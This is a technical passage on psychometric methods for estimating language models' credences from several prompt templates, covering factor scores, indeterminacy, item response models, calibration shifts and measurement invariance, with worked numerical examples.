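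How much the weighting matters depends on the prompts a study combines. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averages five probabilities from the same prompt to get a model's reference belief about an event. Equal weights are right here because the five runs are interchangeable. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) measures each belief with five questions, in formats that include agreement scales, yes-or-no and true-or-false, to make the score more stable. The loadings may differ a good deal across such different formats, and an equally weighted average could then be less reliable than one of the questions alone.

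Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, defend plain sums against critics who prefer factor scores. Weights estimated from one sample are specific to that sample, whereas sums computed the same way can be compared across studies. Weighted and unweighted sums also become nearly indistinguishable as the number of items grows. Both points apply to prompts. Even in the four-template example, the plain average and the optimal score correlate at .95. When the loadings are more alike, the choice of score makes little difference. In one condition of the simulations in *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026), the sum score had a reliability of .800 and the optimal score .818.

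The weights don't have to be exact either. If the researcher wrongly estimated the two largest loadings as .85 each, the weighted score's reliability would fall only from .87 to .86. It matters more to avoid giving prompts like the betting template the same weight as prompts like the percentage one, and just dropping the worst prompts achieves most of the gain from weighting.

A single good prompt may be nearly enough to estimate a credence. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's other answers in two ways, first from its numerical probability alone and then from all its remaining answers. For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the remaining answers, measured as the improvement over chance in ranking cases correctly. It did significantly worse for weak models, so the value of extra prompts depends on the model as well as on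 the prompts.

### From four answers to one score

A *factor score* is an estimate of η for one proposition. Suppose the model answers the four templates about Lake Baikal with 90%, 75%, 60% and 50%. The researcher converts each answer to log-odds, subtracts the template's intercept and divides by 1.5 to get a standardized answer z. Since z is expected to equal λη, where λ is the loading, z/λ is that template's estimate of η. This estimate has error variance ψ/λ² and precision λ²/ψ, the reciprocal of the variance.

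| Template | Answer | Log-odds | Intercept | z | Estimate of η (z/λ) | Precision (λ²/ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 90% | 2.20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 4.26 |
| Frequency | 75% | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.78 |
| Falsity | 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Betting | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The *Bartlett score* is the precision-weighted average of the four estimates. Here it is 6.04/6.79 = 0.89, with a standard error of 1/√6.79 = 0.38. For any fixed η, Bartlett scores equal η on average.

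The *regression score* also uses the mean and variance of η among the other propositions, which are 0 and 1. This works like adding a fifth estimate with a value of 0 and a precision of 1. The sum of the weighted estimates stays at 6.04 while the total precision rises to 7.79, so the score is 0.77 with a standard error of 1/√7.79 = 0.36. With one factor, the regression score is exactly the Bartlett score times the reliability, as *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* points out, and here .87 × 0.89 = 0.77. The regression score typically has a smaller error than the Bartlett score, but it understates how far unusual propositions lie from the average, because the extra estimate pulls every score toward the mean of the set.

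A score of 0.89 means that the Lake Baikal proposition is 0.89 standard deviations above the average proposition in the table. Converting the score to a probability requires an anchor template. On the percentage template's scale, the Bartlett score corresponds to log-odds of 0.70 + 1.35 × 0.89 = 1.90, or a probability of .87, and one standard error either way covers .80 to .92. The regression score gives .85, with a range from .78 to .90. The model's answer to the percentage template was .90, and the other three templates lower the estimate slightly.

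The same Bartlett score corresponds to .80 on the frequency template's scale and .63 on the betting template's. The standard error doesn't cover these differences, since it describes uncertainty about η with the anchor fixed and the loadings treated as known exactly. A paper that reports a latent credence of .87 should therefore name the template that supplies the scale.

When every proposition has answers to the same templates, the choice between the two scores is unimportant for most purposes. They then rank propositions identically, and *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (Beauducel, Harms and Hilger, 2016) proves that with one factor they are equally reliable. The rankings can differ when some answers are missing. Suppose a model refuses three of the four prompts about a proposition and gives only betting odds, with z = 1. The Bartlett score is then 1/.4 = 2.5, with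 a standard error of 2.29, which would put the proposition far above Lake Baikal because of one very noisy answer. The regression score is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.92. Where refusals are common, the regression score is safer for ranking.

The regression score has a weakness too, because shrinkage pulls the score for Lake Baikal toward the average of whichever propositions the researcher included, here .67 on the percentage scale. In a table of mostly doubtful claims, it would pull the score toward a lower value, even if the model's answers about the lake were the same. This is a reason to prefer Bartlett scores when comparing credences across different sets of propositions.

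Both scores also assume that a template has the same loading for every proposition. But a betting prompt might track the model's confidence well for elections and hardly at all for geography. *How to improve the regression factor score predictor* (2025) notes, citing earlier work on people, that scores correlate less with the factor when loadings differ between individuals, and that this affects Bartlett scores more than regression scores.

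### Different factors that fit the same answers

Even if the loadings are known exactly and there are no refusals, the four answers don't determine η. Each proposition gives four equations, one per template, in five unknowns, η and the four errors. Beauducel and colleagues make the general point that the common and unique factors together outnumber the observed variables, so no calculation can recover the factor scores. This is called *factor indeterminacy*. Waller (2023) writes in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that E. B. Wilson pointed it out almost a century ago and that many textbooks still leave it out.

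One can construct the alternatives directly. Split η into the regression score and a remainder. In the example the remainder has a variance of 1 − .87 = .13 and is uncorrelated with the answers to all four templates. The model requires nothing else of it, so a column of suitably adjusted random numbers would serve equally well. Reversing the sign of the remainder for every proposition gives a second set of values for η, with the same loadings and a perfect fit to the same answers. The two sets correlate at

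2 × .87 − 1 = .74

and no two admissible sets can correlate less.

With a minimum correlation of .74, any two sets of credences that fit equally well would order the propositions in broadly the same way. With four templates as weak as the betting prompt, the optimal score would have a reliability of .43 and the minimum would be −.14. Two sets of "credences" could then fit equally well but tend slightly to order the propositions in opposite ways. Using better templates, or more of them, raises the minimum. Eight templates, two of each kind in the example, would raise it to .86. The Personality Project's chapter reports minimum correlations of .91 and .85 for the two factors behind eight bodily measurements such as height and arm span. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* shows that true scores are indeterminate in the same way, so returning to classical test theory would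 not avoid the problem.

Indeterminacy is more than the standard error, although the variance of the remainder, .13, is the square of the regression score's standard error. A standard error suggests that each proposition has one definite η, which the researcher has located imprecisely, but the answers also don't determine which variable η is. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) argues that this is a distinct uncertainty in the measurement and a threat to its validity, because it makes the relation between the factor and the concept it is supposed to represent less clear.

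The difference appears when a researcher correlates the factor with another variable. Suppose that how often a topic appears in a model's training text is uncorrelated with the answers to all four templates. One admissible version of η correlates with that frequency at .36, and another at −.36. Both reproduce every correlation in the table, so a researcher can't choose between them using the four templates alone. Adding templates with high loadings narrows the range, which is ±.26 with the eight templates just described.

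## Item response models for yes-or-no answers, ratings and probabilities

The one-factor model assumes that each answer rises in a straight line with the factor. A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so only the probability of a yes can rise this way, and it has to stay between 0 and 1. For example, let z be the latent value of a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that a template gets a yes with probability .165 when z = .10 and .50 when z = .20. If these probabilities are plotted against the log-odds of z, a straight line through the two points predicts a probability of 1.07 at z = .50.

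Correlations between yes-or-no answers are misleading too. For example, one noiseless prompt might get a yes whenever z exceeds .20, and another whenever z exceeds .80. Both answers depend only on z, but if the propositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the answers correlate at just .25 because they differ for every proposition between the thresholds. Two noiseless prompts with the same threshold would correlate at 1. An ordinary factor analysis could therefore find an extra factor among prompts that merely have similar thresholds. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) showed that the relation between a test score and the trait behind it depends on the difficulties and intercorrelations of the items.

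Item response theory replaces the line with a *response function*, a curve that gives the probability of each possible answer at each latent value. The function's form depends on the answer format.

### Yes or no

The simplest response function is the Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, extend to study language models that grade students' answers. Applied to prompts, it reads

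logit P(yes) = logit(z) − b

where logit(p) is short for the log-odds of p, and b is the template's threshold in log-odds. All templates have equally steep curves in this model, so a sharp prompt and a vague one can differ only in threshold. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, the counterpart of a loading:

logit P(yes) = a(logit(z) − b)

For example, a template with logit P(yes) = 2.77 + 2·logit(z) has a discrimination of 2. Yes and no are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, at logit(z) = −1.39, so the threshold is z = .20. At z = .50 the right-hand side is 2.77 and P(yes) is .94. At z = .10 it is 2.77 − 4.39 = −1.62, and P(yes) is .165.

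How much an answer helps to locate z also varies with z. The *information* in a yes-or-no answer is

I = a² P(1 − P)

which is the precision it contributes to an estimate of logit(z). For this template the information is 4 × .5 × .5 = 1.00 at the threshold, 0.55 at z = .10 and 0.22 at z = .50. It's low at .50 because a yes is nearly certain there and would be nearly certain at .60 as well, so getting one hardly distinguishes the two. Templates with other thresholds fill the gap:

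| z | Threshold .20 | Threshold .50 | Threshold .80 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| .20 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.24 |
| .50 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| .80 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| .90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The standard error is 1/√I, which is about 0.90 in log-odds for a proposition at z = .80 when the three templates are used together. Three independent templates that all had a threshold of .20 would be more precise at .20, where their information would be 3.00, but at .80 it would be 0.047, with a standard error of 4.6. A percentage template with a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1 has an information of 1 everywhere, while a yes-or-no template with a discrimination of 2 reaches 1 only at its threshold.

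### Ratings

Samejima (1968), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, compared graded scoring with the usual right-or-wrong scoring. The resulting *graded response model* treats a rating from 1 to 5 as four yes-or-no questions with one discrimination and rising thresholds:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(logit(z) − b_k)))

One can think of the rating as the band that a hidden continuous response falls into. This response equals logit(z) plus noise, and the noise is smaller when a is larger.

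Suppose a = 2 and the thresholds lie at z = .20, .40, .60 and .80. For a proposition at z = .70, the probabilities of a rating of at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 are .99, .92, .71 and .25. Subtracting neighboring values gives probabilities of .01, .06, .22, .45 and .25 for ratings 1 through 5. The most likely rating is 4, but the model gives a different one more than half the time.

The information in this rating is 1.17 at z = .70 and 1.09 at z = .20. A yes-or-no template with the same discrimination and a threshold of .60 gives 0.83 and 0.11 at those points. Observing the hidden response directly would give a²/3 = 1.33, so a scale with more than five points could add little, provided the thresholds are well spread. Dai and Wang compared scales by how well confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst for every model, perhaps because the ratings cluster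 near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 did better than one from 0 to 100, relative to each model's accuracy.

### Stated probabilities

Samejima also devised a *continuous response model*, which can be used for percentages. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) describes the model, which maps a bounded score onto an unbounded scale and gives each item a discrimination, a difficulty and a scaling coefficient. If the unbounded scale is log-odds and the errors are normal, this is the one-factor model in different notation. For example, the percentage template with an intercept of 0.70 and a loading of 1.35 has a scaling coefficient of 1.35, a difficulty of −0.52 and a discrimination of 2.06. The square of the discrimination is the template's precision, 4.26.

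The other approach leaves the answer on the probability scale and gives it a beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. In the version that Smolin and Wilder use, the stated probability follows

Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

with mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1). The parameter φ sets the precision. With φ = 10, the answers have a standard deviation of .15 at z = .50 and .07 at z = .95, which resembles the inverted U that Zhu and Griffiths found in repeated answers.

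This version has no intercept or loading of its own. *β³-IRT* (2019) describes an earlier beta model by Noel and Dauvier that has a difficulty parameter for each item but no discrimination or precision parameter. When the expected answer is .50, that model therefore makes every answer from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is far too noisy for most prompts. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) use a version with both discrimination and precision parameters to model people's scores on cognitive tests. They chose the beta distribution because a normal distribution doesn't account for the highest and lowest possible scores.

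A third way is to use the probability of the token "yes", which, if a model answers yes or no immediately, equals the long-run frequency of yes without the sampling noise. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fit one two-parameter logistic model to both token probabilities and right-or-wrong answers, with language models as the rows and benchmark questions as the columns. Their method assumes that the token probabilities have the same expected value as the binary answers, but it doesn't need their full distribution. This assumption may fail when a model reasons before it answers. In simulations where the assumption held, adding models with token probabilities improved the estimates of the questions' parameters more efficiently than adding models with binary answers. Adding many binary answers to precise probabilities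 could increase the error, because the method weighted every observation equally.

### Anchoring the latent scale

Like the one-factor model, these models leave the scale of the latent values undetermined. If the analyst fixes the scale by setting their mean to 0 and their variance to 1, a threshold of −0.5 is half a standard deviation below the average proposition's latent value. It doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

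Using the percentage template as the anchor, as in Smolin and Wilder's beta distribution, lets us read the yes-or-no template's threshold of .20 as a probability. This assumes that the percentage template is unbiased at every level of z. If it adds 1.35 to the log-odds, as in one reading of the Lake Baikal table, an anchored value of .20 corresponds to a credence of .06, and .50 corresponds to .21. The predicted answers are the same with or without this bias.

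The straight line in log-odds is a separate assumption that can be tested against the data. When Smolin and Wilder replaced the line with a flexible curve that only had to rise, the predictions were almost equally accurate. This supports the shape of their response functions, but it doesn't show that the anchor is accurate.

### From the response functions to one proposition

Fitting the model means estimating thresholds and discriminations without knowing z for any proposition. One option is to estimate everything jointly, as Takayama and Shimizu do, alternating between the latent values and the item parameters. With few templates, this can give very inaccurate estimates. With two yes-or-no templates under the Rasch model, for example, only propositions with one yes and one no are informative about the difference between the thresholds. Joint estimation places each of these propositions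 exactly midway between the two thresholds, so each threshold is only half the difference away. The estimated difference must therefore be twice the true one to explain the answers, however many propositions there are.

*Marginal* estimation avoids this by averaging over the possible values of z instead of choosing one. The likelihood is

L = Π_i ∫ P(z) Π_j P(answer_ij | z) dz

where P(z) is the distribution of latent values among the propositions. Software searches for the template parameters, and usually the shape of P(z), that make L largest. Multiplying over the templates j requires *local independence*, the assumption that answers to different templates are unrelated once z is fixed.

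With the parameters in hand, the same product gives a posterior distribution for a single proposition. Suppose a model answers yes to the template with a threshold of .20, no to the one with a threshold of .80, and 70% to a percentage template with φ = 10. To keep the arithmetic short, let z take only five values, each with a prior probability of .20:

| z | P(yes), threshold .20 | P(no), threshold .80 | Density of 70% | Product | Posterior |
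|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .165 | .999 | 0.001 | 0.00 | .00 |
| .30 | .746 | .989 | 0.090 | 0.07 | .02 |
| .50 | .941 | .941 | 1.225 | 1.09 | .34 |
| .70 | .989 | .746 | 2.668 | 1.97 | .61 |
| .90 | .999 | .165 | 0.519 | 0.09 | .03 |

The average of the products, 0.64, is this proposition's factor in L. Dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, which has a mean of .63. With the percentage alone, the mean would be .66, and the posterior probability of z = .90 would be .12 instead of .03. The refusal at a threshold of .80 accounts for most of that difference. Smolin and Wilder do the same calculation with 128 values of z and a prior whose shape they estimate from the data.

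### Seven judges and four versions of a prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted the graded response model to language models' ratings of texts and images. The latent variable in their study is the quality of the text or image, as reflected in the ratings, rather than the model's credence in a proposition. Each judge's ratings form a table with the same layout as a table of credences, with a row for each text or image and a column for each version of the prompt.

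The seven judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. They rated news summaries, replies in conversations, answers to user queries, and generated or edited images. Each prompt had four versions: the original, one with typos in five words, one with up to three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. The item response model had a separate discrimination and set of thresholds for each version, but used the same latent quality θ for a given text across all four.

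Choi and colleagues derive two measures of consistency from the fitted model. For the first, they take the texts that received the same rating under one version, compute the variance of θ among them, and average this over the ratings. C_V is the standard deviation of this average across the four versions, divided by its mean, and they accept values below .10. The second is the marginal reliability,

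ρ = Var(estimated θ) / (Var(estimated θ) + average posterior variance of θ)

for which they require .7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. C_V was generally below .30 for texts but ranged from .16 to 1.32 for images, where it was always at least 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Marginal reliability was still high for images, at .80 to .96. For summaries it was .81 to .94 on three of the four criteria, but four of the seven judges fell below .7 on factual consistency. It was lowest, at .34 to .53, when judges rated whether a conversational reply was understandable. More detailed instructions tended to lower C_V and barely changed ρ. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ from .57–.87 to .90–.95, and a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

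C_V is a strange measure of consistency because it compares how tightly each version's ratings group the texts. Four equally noisy versions would have a C_V near zero even if they often disagreed. If the variances are all tiny, a small difference between them can produce a large C_V. This may partly explain the result for the images, because Choi and colleagues also computed McDonald's omega from the raw ratings of the images and got .91 to .97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

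A more serious problem with the cutoff for ρ, which Zhu criticizes, is that ρ depends on the texts as well as the judge. Choi and colleagues attribute a low ρ to "fundamental model limitations". Understandability was a yes-or-no rating, and its omega was .90 to .98, so the four versions largely agreed. Suppose each version has a discrimination of 3 on a scale where θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the threshold lies at the average text, the four versions together provide an information of 9 about that text. If nearly all the replies are understandable and the threshold lies two standard deviations below the average, the information about the average text is only 0.09. The judge discriminates equally sharply in both cases, but ρ would be far lower in the second, much as range restriction lowers alpha.

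### Near-duplicates, piled-up answers and curves that don't rise

Choi and colleagues describe their four versions as independently distorted measurements of one quality. The errors probably aren't independent when versions differ by a few typos or line breaks, because a judge that scores a text wrongly under one version is likely to do so under the others. Near-duplicate prompts for eliciting credences have the same problem. In the five-value example, one answer of 70% gives z = .70 a posterior probability of .59. Entering the same answer four times, as if from four independent templates, raises that to .96 without any new evidence.

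Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes memory between questions but doesn't guarantee local independence, because two answers might still both depend on further factors, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. A common check, Q3, subtracts the fitted model's expected answers from the actual ones and correlates the remainders for each pair of items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to a language model judge's verdicts, with 48 responses per prompt. Because Q3 is biased in such small samples, the paper simulates data that satisfy local independence and flags only pairs whose correlation is larger in magnitude than 95% of the simulated ones. If some templates are dependent, the analyst can average them into one or add a term for what they share. For student answers to the same question,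 Cong and colleagues added a separate term for each combination of grader and question.

The beta model gives no usable probability to answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so Smolin and Wilder move them to .0001 and .9999. The choice of replacement values can matter a lot. With φ = 10, the likelihood ratio favoring z = .95 over z = .70 is 316 times larger if the analyst records an answer of 100% as .9999 rather than .999. Merkle and colleagues avoid the problem by using a graded response model for whether a score is at the bottom, at the top or in between, and a beta distribution only for the scores in between. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 100 on most of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on only 79% of those, their approach seems much safer than treating 100 as slightly less than certainty.

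The models in Dai and Wang's study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, so a graded response model with a few categories might describe their percentages better than a continuous curve. Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found at most 12 distinct values in ordinary stated confidences and at least 630 after averaging over the probabilities of the possible digits.

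A graded response model can't estimate a threshold for a rating that never occurs. If a language model uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, its answers determine only two of the four thresholds. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges by their latent values rather than by their thresholds and discriminations. With credences, a researcher can add propositions that the language model is likely to consider false, and merge any categories that remain empty.

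The threshold, in log-odds, is the negative of the intercept divided by the slope, so it becomes meaningless when the curve is nearly flat. With a slope of 0.02, an intercept of 0.1 puts the threshold at z = .007, and an intercept of −0.1 puts it at .993. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models a probability that their answer was correct and a rule for when to withhold that answer. The slopes on the log-odds of the given probability ranged from 0.02 to 0.98, and the thresholds of the OLMo 2 models were uninterpretable.

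All these response functions also assume that a higher z never makes a yes less likely. A prompt that asks whether the language model would look up a claim first might get the most yeses near z = .50, which would violate this assumption. The two-parameter model would then estimate a slope near zero and make the prompt look uninformative, although its answers depend on z.

A related check varies the threshold for the same case. As the threshold rises, a consistent model should switch from acting to not acting only once. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so in every case with medium reasoning and in 82 to 90% of cases with no reasoning. Llama 4's rate fell to 56% on the most complex problems. Noise alone should produce some reversals. For example, with a discrimination of 2 and z = .50, the language model would answer no to a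 template with a threshold of .40 and yes to one with a threshold of .60 about 9% of the time. Reversals would count against the fitted curves only if they occurred much more often than the curves predict.

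## What loadings, intercepts and thresholds say about a prompt

The parameters used to combine several answers into one estimate also describe the prompts that produced those answers. If a template's intercept is higher than those of the other templates, the template inflates every answer. If its loading is low, its answers hardly follow the factor. If its prompt-specific variance is large, its answers also depend on something else or are noisy. These faults need different remedies, but two of them can look identical on a single proposition.

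Suppose η is in log-odds, so that η = 0 corresponds to a probability of .50. The expected answer is 1 + η for template A and 1 + 0.25η for template B.

| η | As a probability | Template A | Template B | A after subtracting 1 | B after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | .12 | .27 | .62 | .12 | .38 |
| 0 | .50 | .73 | .73 | .50 | .50 |
| 2 | .88 | .95 | .82 | .88 | .62 |

Both templates give 73% for an even-odds proposition. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds corrects A completely, but B still gives .38 and .62 where it should give .12 and .88. Dividing B's shifted log-odds by 0.25 would correct the averages, but it would also multiply the errors by four. If B's answers have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the rescaled errors have a standard deviation of 2, which is the distance in log-odds from .50 to .88. Subtracting or dividing by a constant doesn't change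 how well B's answers correlate with the factor.

A low loading also distorts the threshold. If A and B were yes-or-no templates with the same intercepts and loadings, A's threshold would be .27 and B's .02. B's real fault is that its answers barely vary with the model's credence, but its threshold would make it look as if it produced a yes to almost any claim. An extreme threshold is not always a fault. The bet in the Lake Baikal example should have a threshold of .75.

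### Estimating a shift with an empty question

Comparing templates shows only how far apart their intercepts are. Measuring how far one template is from neutral requires an input for which the right answer is known to be even odds. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed an input with no content, such as "N/A". They gave GPT-3 one film review labeled Negative and one labeled Positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third, and the model put 61.8% on Positive. Their method, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets for the empty input. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting ln(.618/.382) = 0.48 from the log-odds of Positive, so a review with .80 on Positive drops to .71. "Calibration" here means zeroing an instrument, such as a weighing scale, rather than the more usual checking that stated confidence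 matches accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases they studied typically produced a simple shift in the model's output. With one sentiment prompt, moving the cutoff for Positive from .50 to .68 would have given 94% accuracy. The prompt already ranked the reviews well and needed only a new zero point, as template A does. But contextual calibration can't distinguish template A from template B, because both give 73% when η is zero.

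The empty input may not be neutral either. In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" makes them match, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that the model then leaned toward saying that one follows from the other. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the dataset instead. For credences, a statement and its negation make a better reference, since their log-odds should sum to zero. At η = 2, template A gives log-odds of 3 for the statement and −1 for the negation, and template B gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs average 1, which is the correct shift.

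*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) estimates the shift from about 100 real questions, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often. In their comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four groups of multiple-choice questions. Their own correction raised accuracy by 6.6 to 28.9 points on the yes-or-no sets and changed it by less than a point on the multiple-choice groups.

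The corrections seldom transferred. Bhatt and Ivanova used a strict standard, counting a transfer as successful only if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded 10% of the time to another prompt, 10% to another model, and 22% to another dataset. Failures between prompts are expected if each template has its own intercept. The failures between datasets are more troubling, because they suggest that a template's shift depends on what the questions are about.

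### The same answer from the model or the user

A small change to a template can greatly shift a model's confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models MMLU multiple-choice questions along with one of the four options as the answer, and asked for the model's confidence in that answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when it appeared in the model's turn, by .158 on average when measured by the probability of the token "true", by .181 for percentages, and by .268 for seven verbal levels from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were .076, .112 and .222.

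No single correction would fit all of these models. With percentages, the difference was .015 for Llama 3.1 70B and .354 for Qwen3 30B.

The difference alone doesn't show which version is closer to the model's credence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident in their own answers because confidence matched accuracy better when the answer was attributed to the user. They also added up the confidences in the four options, which should total 100%. Depending on the answer format, the average total ran from about 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's, so attributing the answer to the user reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. A total above 100% doesn't have to come from a shift, though. A template that returned 50% for every option would total 200%, and its problem would be a loading of zero.

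The own-answer template seems to have a lower loading as well as a shift in log-odds. A constant shift alone would barely move probabilities near 0, but the gap was most pronounced among wrong answers that received almost no confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the model. If the loading is lower, subtracting a constant would correct only part of the effect. The evidence is weak because the plot pools six models with very different gaps.

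Comments about the model can also raise the confidence it states without making that confidence more informative. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, starting prompts with cues such as criticism or approval inflated stated confidence but did not bring it closer to the token probabilities.

### Templates that nearly always return the same number

An answer that never changes can't correlate with anything. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the usable percentages were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. The models answered 59 to 76% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy didn't justify such confidence.

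A template might return 95% for 92 of every 100 propositions and 80% for the other eight. Its answers would have a standard deviation of 0.42 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the templates in the earlier factor-analysis example. If η has a variance of 1, the unstandardized loading can't exceed 0.42. If η is also normally distributed, the standardized loading would be only .55 even if the lower answers went to the propositions with the lowest η. Subtracting a constant or stretching the scale wouldn't separate the 92 in every 100 propositions that received the same answer.

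The few lower answers carried some information. Confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 53 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cacioli therefore limits the conclusion to what these models report when prompted this way, and doesn't infer that they have no internal measure of uncertainty. Each percentage also concerned an answer the model had just chosen, so the same template might produce more varied percentages on a list that included obvious falsehoods.

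After the scale was changed to ten verbal classes, most models no longer gave the top confidence rating to nearly everything, but the accuracy of five of the seven fell below 5%. This may be because the models were told to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but weren't told to answer the question. A researcher who looked only at the spread of the confidences would have thought the new template was better.

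### Prompt-specific variance and reversed answers

Large prompt-specific variance can be random noise or a consistent response to something other than the factor. Repeating the template distinguishes the two. In the earlier example, the factor explains .16 of the betting template's variance. If two runs of that template correlate at .80, then .20 of the variance is noise and the remaining .64 is specific to the template.

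To identify the specific part, one can subtract the fitted answer, ν + λη, from the actual answer and see what the remainder correlates with. For example, if a template is worded as "How many experts out of 100 would agree?", the remainders might be positive for widely repeated statements and negative for true but obscure ones.

A negative loading usually has a simpler explanation. The sign of the falsity template's loading reverses if the analyst forgets to subtract its answers from 100%, or if the model overlooks the word "false" and gives the probability that the statement is true. If the model did this for a quarter of the propositions, chosen at random, a loading of .6 would fall to about .3. At one half the loading would be zero, and above that it would be negative. A weak positive loading can therefore also be a sign of misreading. Answers to obvious propositions help detect it. A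 model that gives a 99% probability that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is false has probably misread the prompt.

Language models also respond inconsistently to reverse-worded items on psychological questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues in which scores on items worded in opposite directions correlated at +.61 to +.81, whereas in people they correlated at −.69 to −.82. A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content would produce the positive correlations.

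### Which parts of a prompt move the answers

To fix a bad prompt template, a researcher needs to know which part of it is responsible. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied the parts systematically, though with questions about personality rather than confidence. They told 13 small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) to answer as one of five invented people. They wrote five versions of each person's description and crossed these with five versions of the task instruction, five paraphrases of the questionnaire item and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5, A–E or x1–x5, which gave 3,125 prompts per model and item.

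They then compared the models' probabilities for the five possible ratings. They measured the distance between two distributions as the smallest average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For example, moving half the probability from a rating of 3 to a rating of 4 is a distance of 0.5. On a standard personality inventory, the distributions for prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model.

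In most models, changing the task instruction or the answer symbols shifted the ratings more than paraphrasing the item or the person's description. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and the Llama models to the symbols. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, these four changes together explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of person did. If confidence prompts behave similarly, a study that only paraphrases the question will miss the largest source of disagreement between templates.

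This distance doesn't separate shifts from loadings. It would be the same for a new instruction that raised every rating by half a point as for one that raised half of the ratings and lowered the other half by the same amount. A factor model would attribute the uniform rise to the intercept, and the mixed movement to the loading or the prompt-specific variance. A small distance can also reflect a failure to process part of the prompt, which is how Schwager and colleagues interpret the fact that Llama-3.2-1B hardly responded to some of the changes. Likewise, a confidence rating that stays at 95% however the template is worded may also stay at 95% for every proposition.

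### The same template on different topics

So far each template has had one intercept and one loading for all propositions. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that these parameters stay the same across groups. *Position* (2025), which applies the idea to personality tests of language models, uses William Meredith's definition from 1993. With topics as the groups, it reads

P(answer | η, topic) = P(answer | η)

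Suppose a percentage template has an intercept of 0.70 on all topics and a loading of 1.35 on history but only 0.45 on medicine, perhaps because training has made the model cautious about medical claims. For a medical proposition with η = 1, the expected answer is 1.15 in log-odds, or 76%. A researcher who applied the history loading would estimate η as (1.15 − 0.70)/1.35 = 0.33. For η = −1, the estimate would be −0.33. The model would seem to have no strong opinions about medicine, but only because the template's loading is lower on that topic.

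Researchers test invariance in steps, which D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, set out for ratings:

1. *Configural* invariance requires the same number of factors, measured by the same templates, in every topic.
2. *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings.
3. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, or equal thresholds for ratings and yes-or-no answers.

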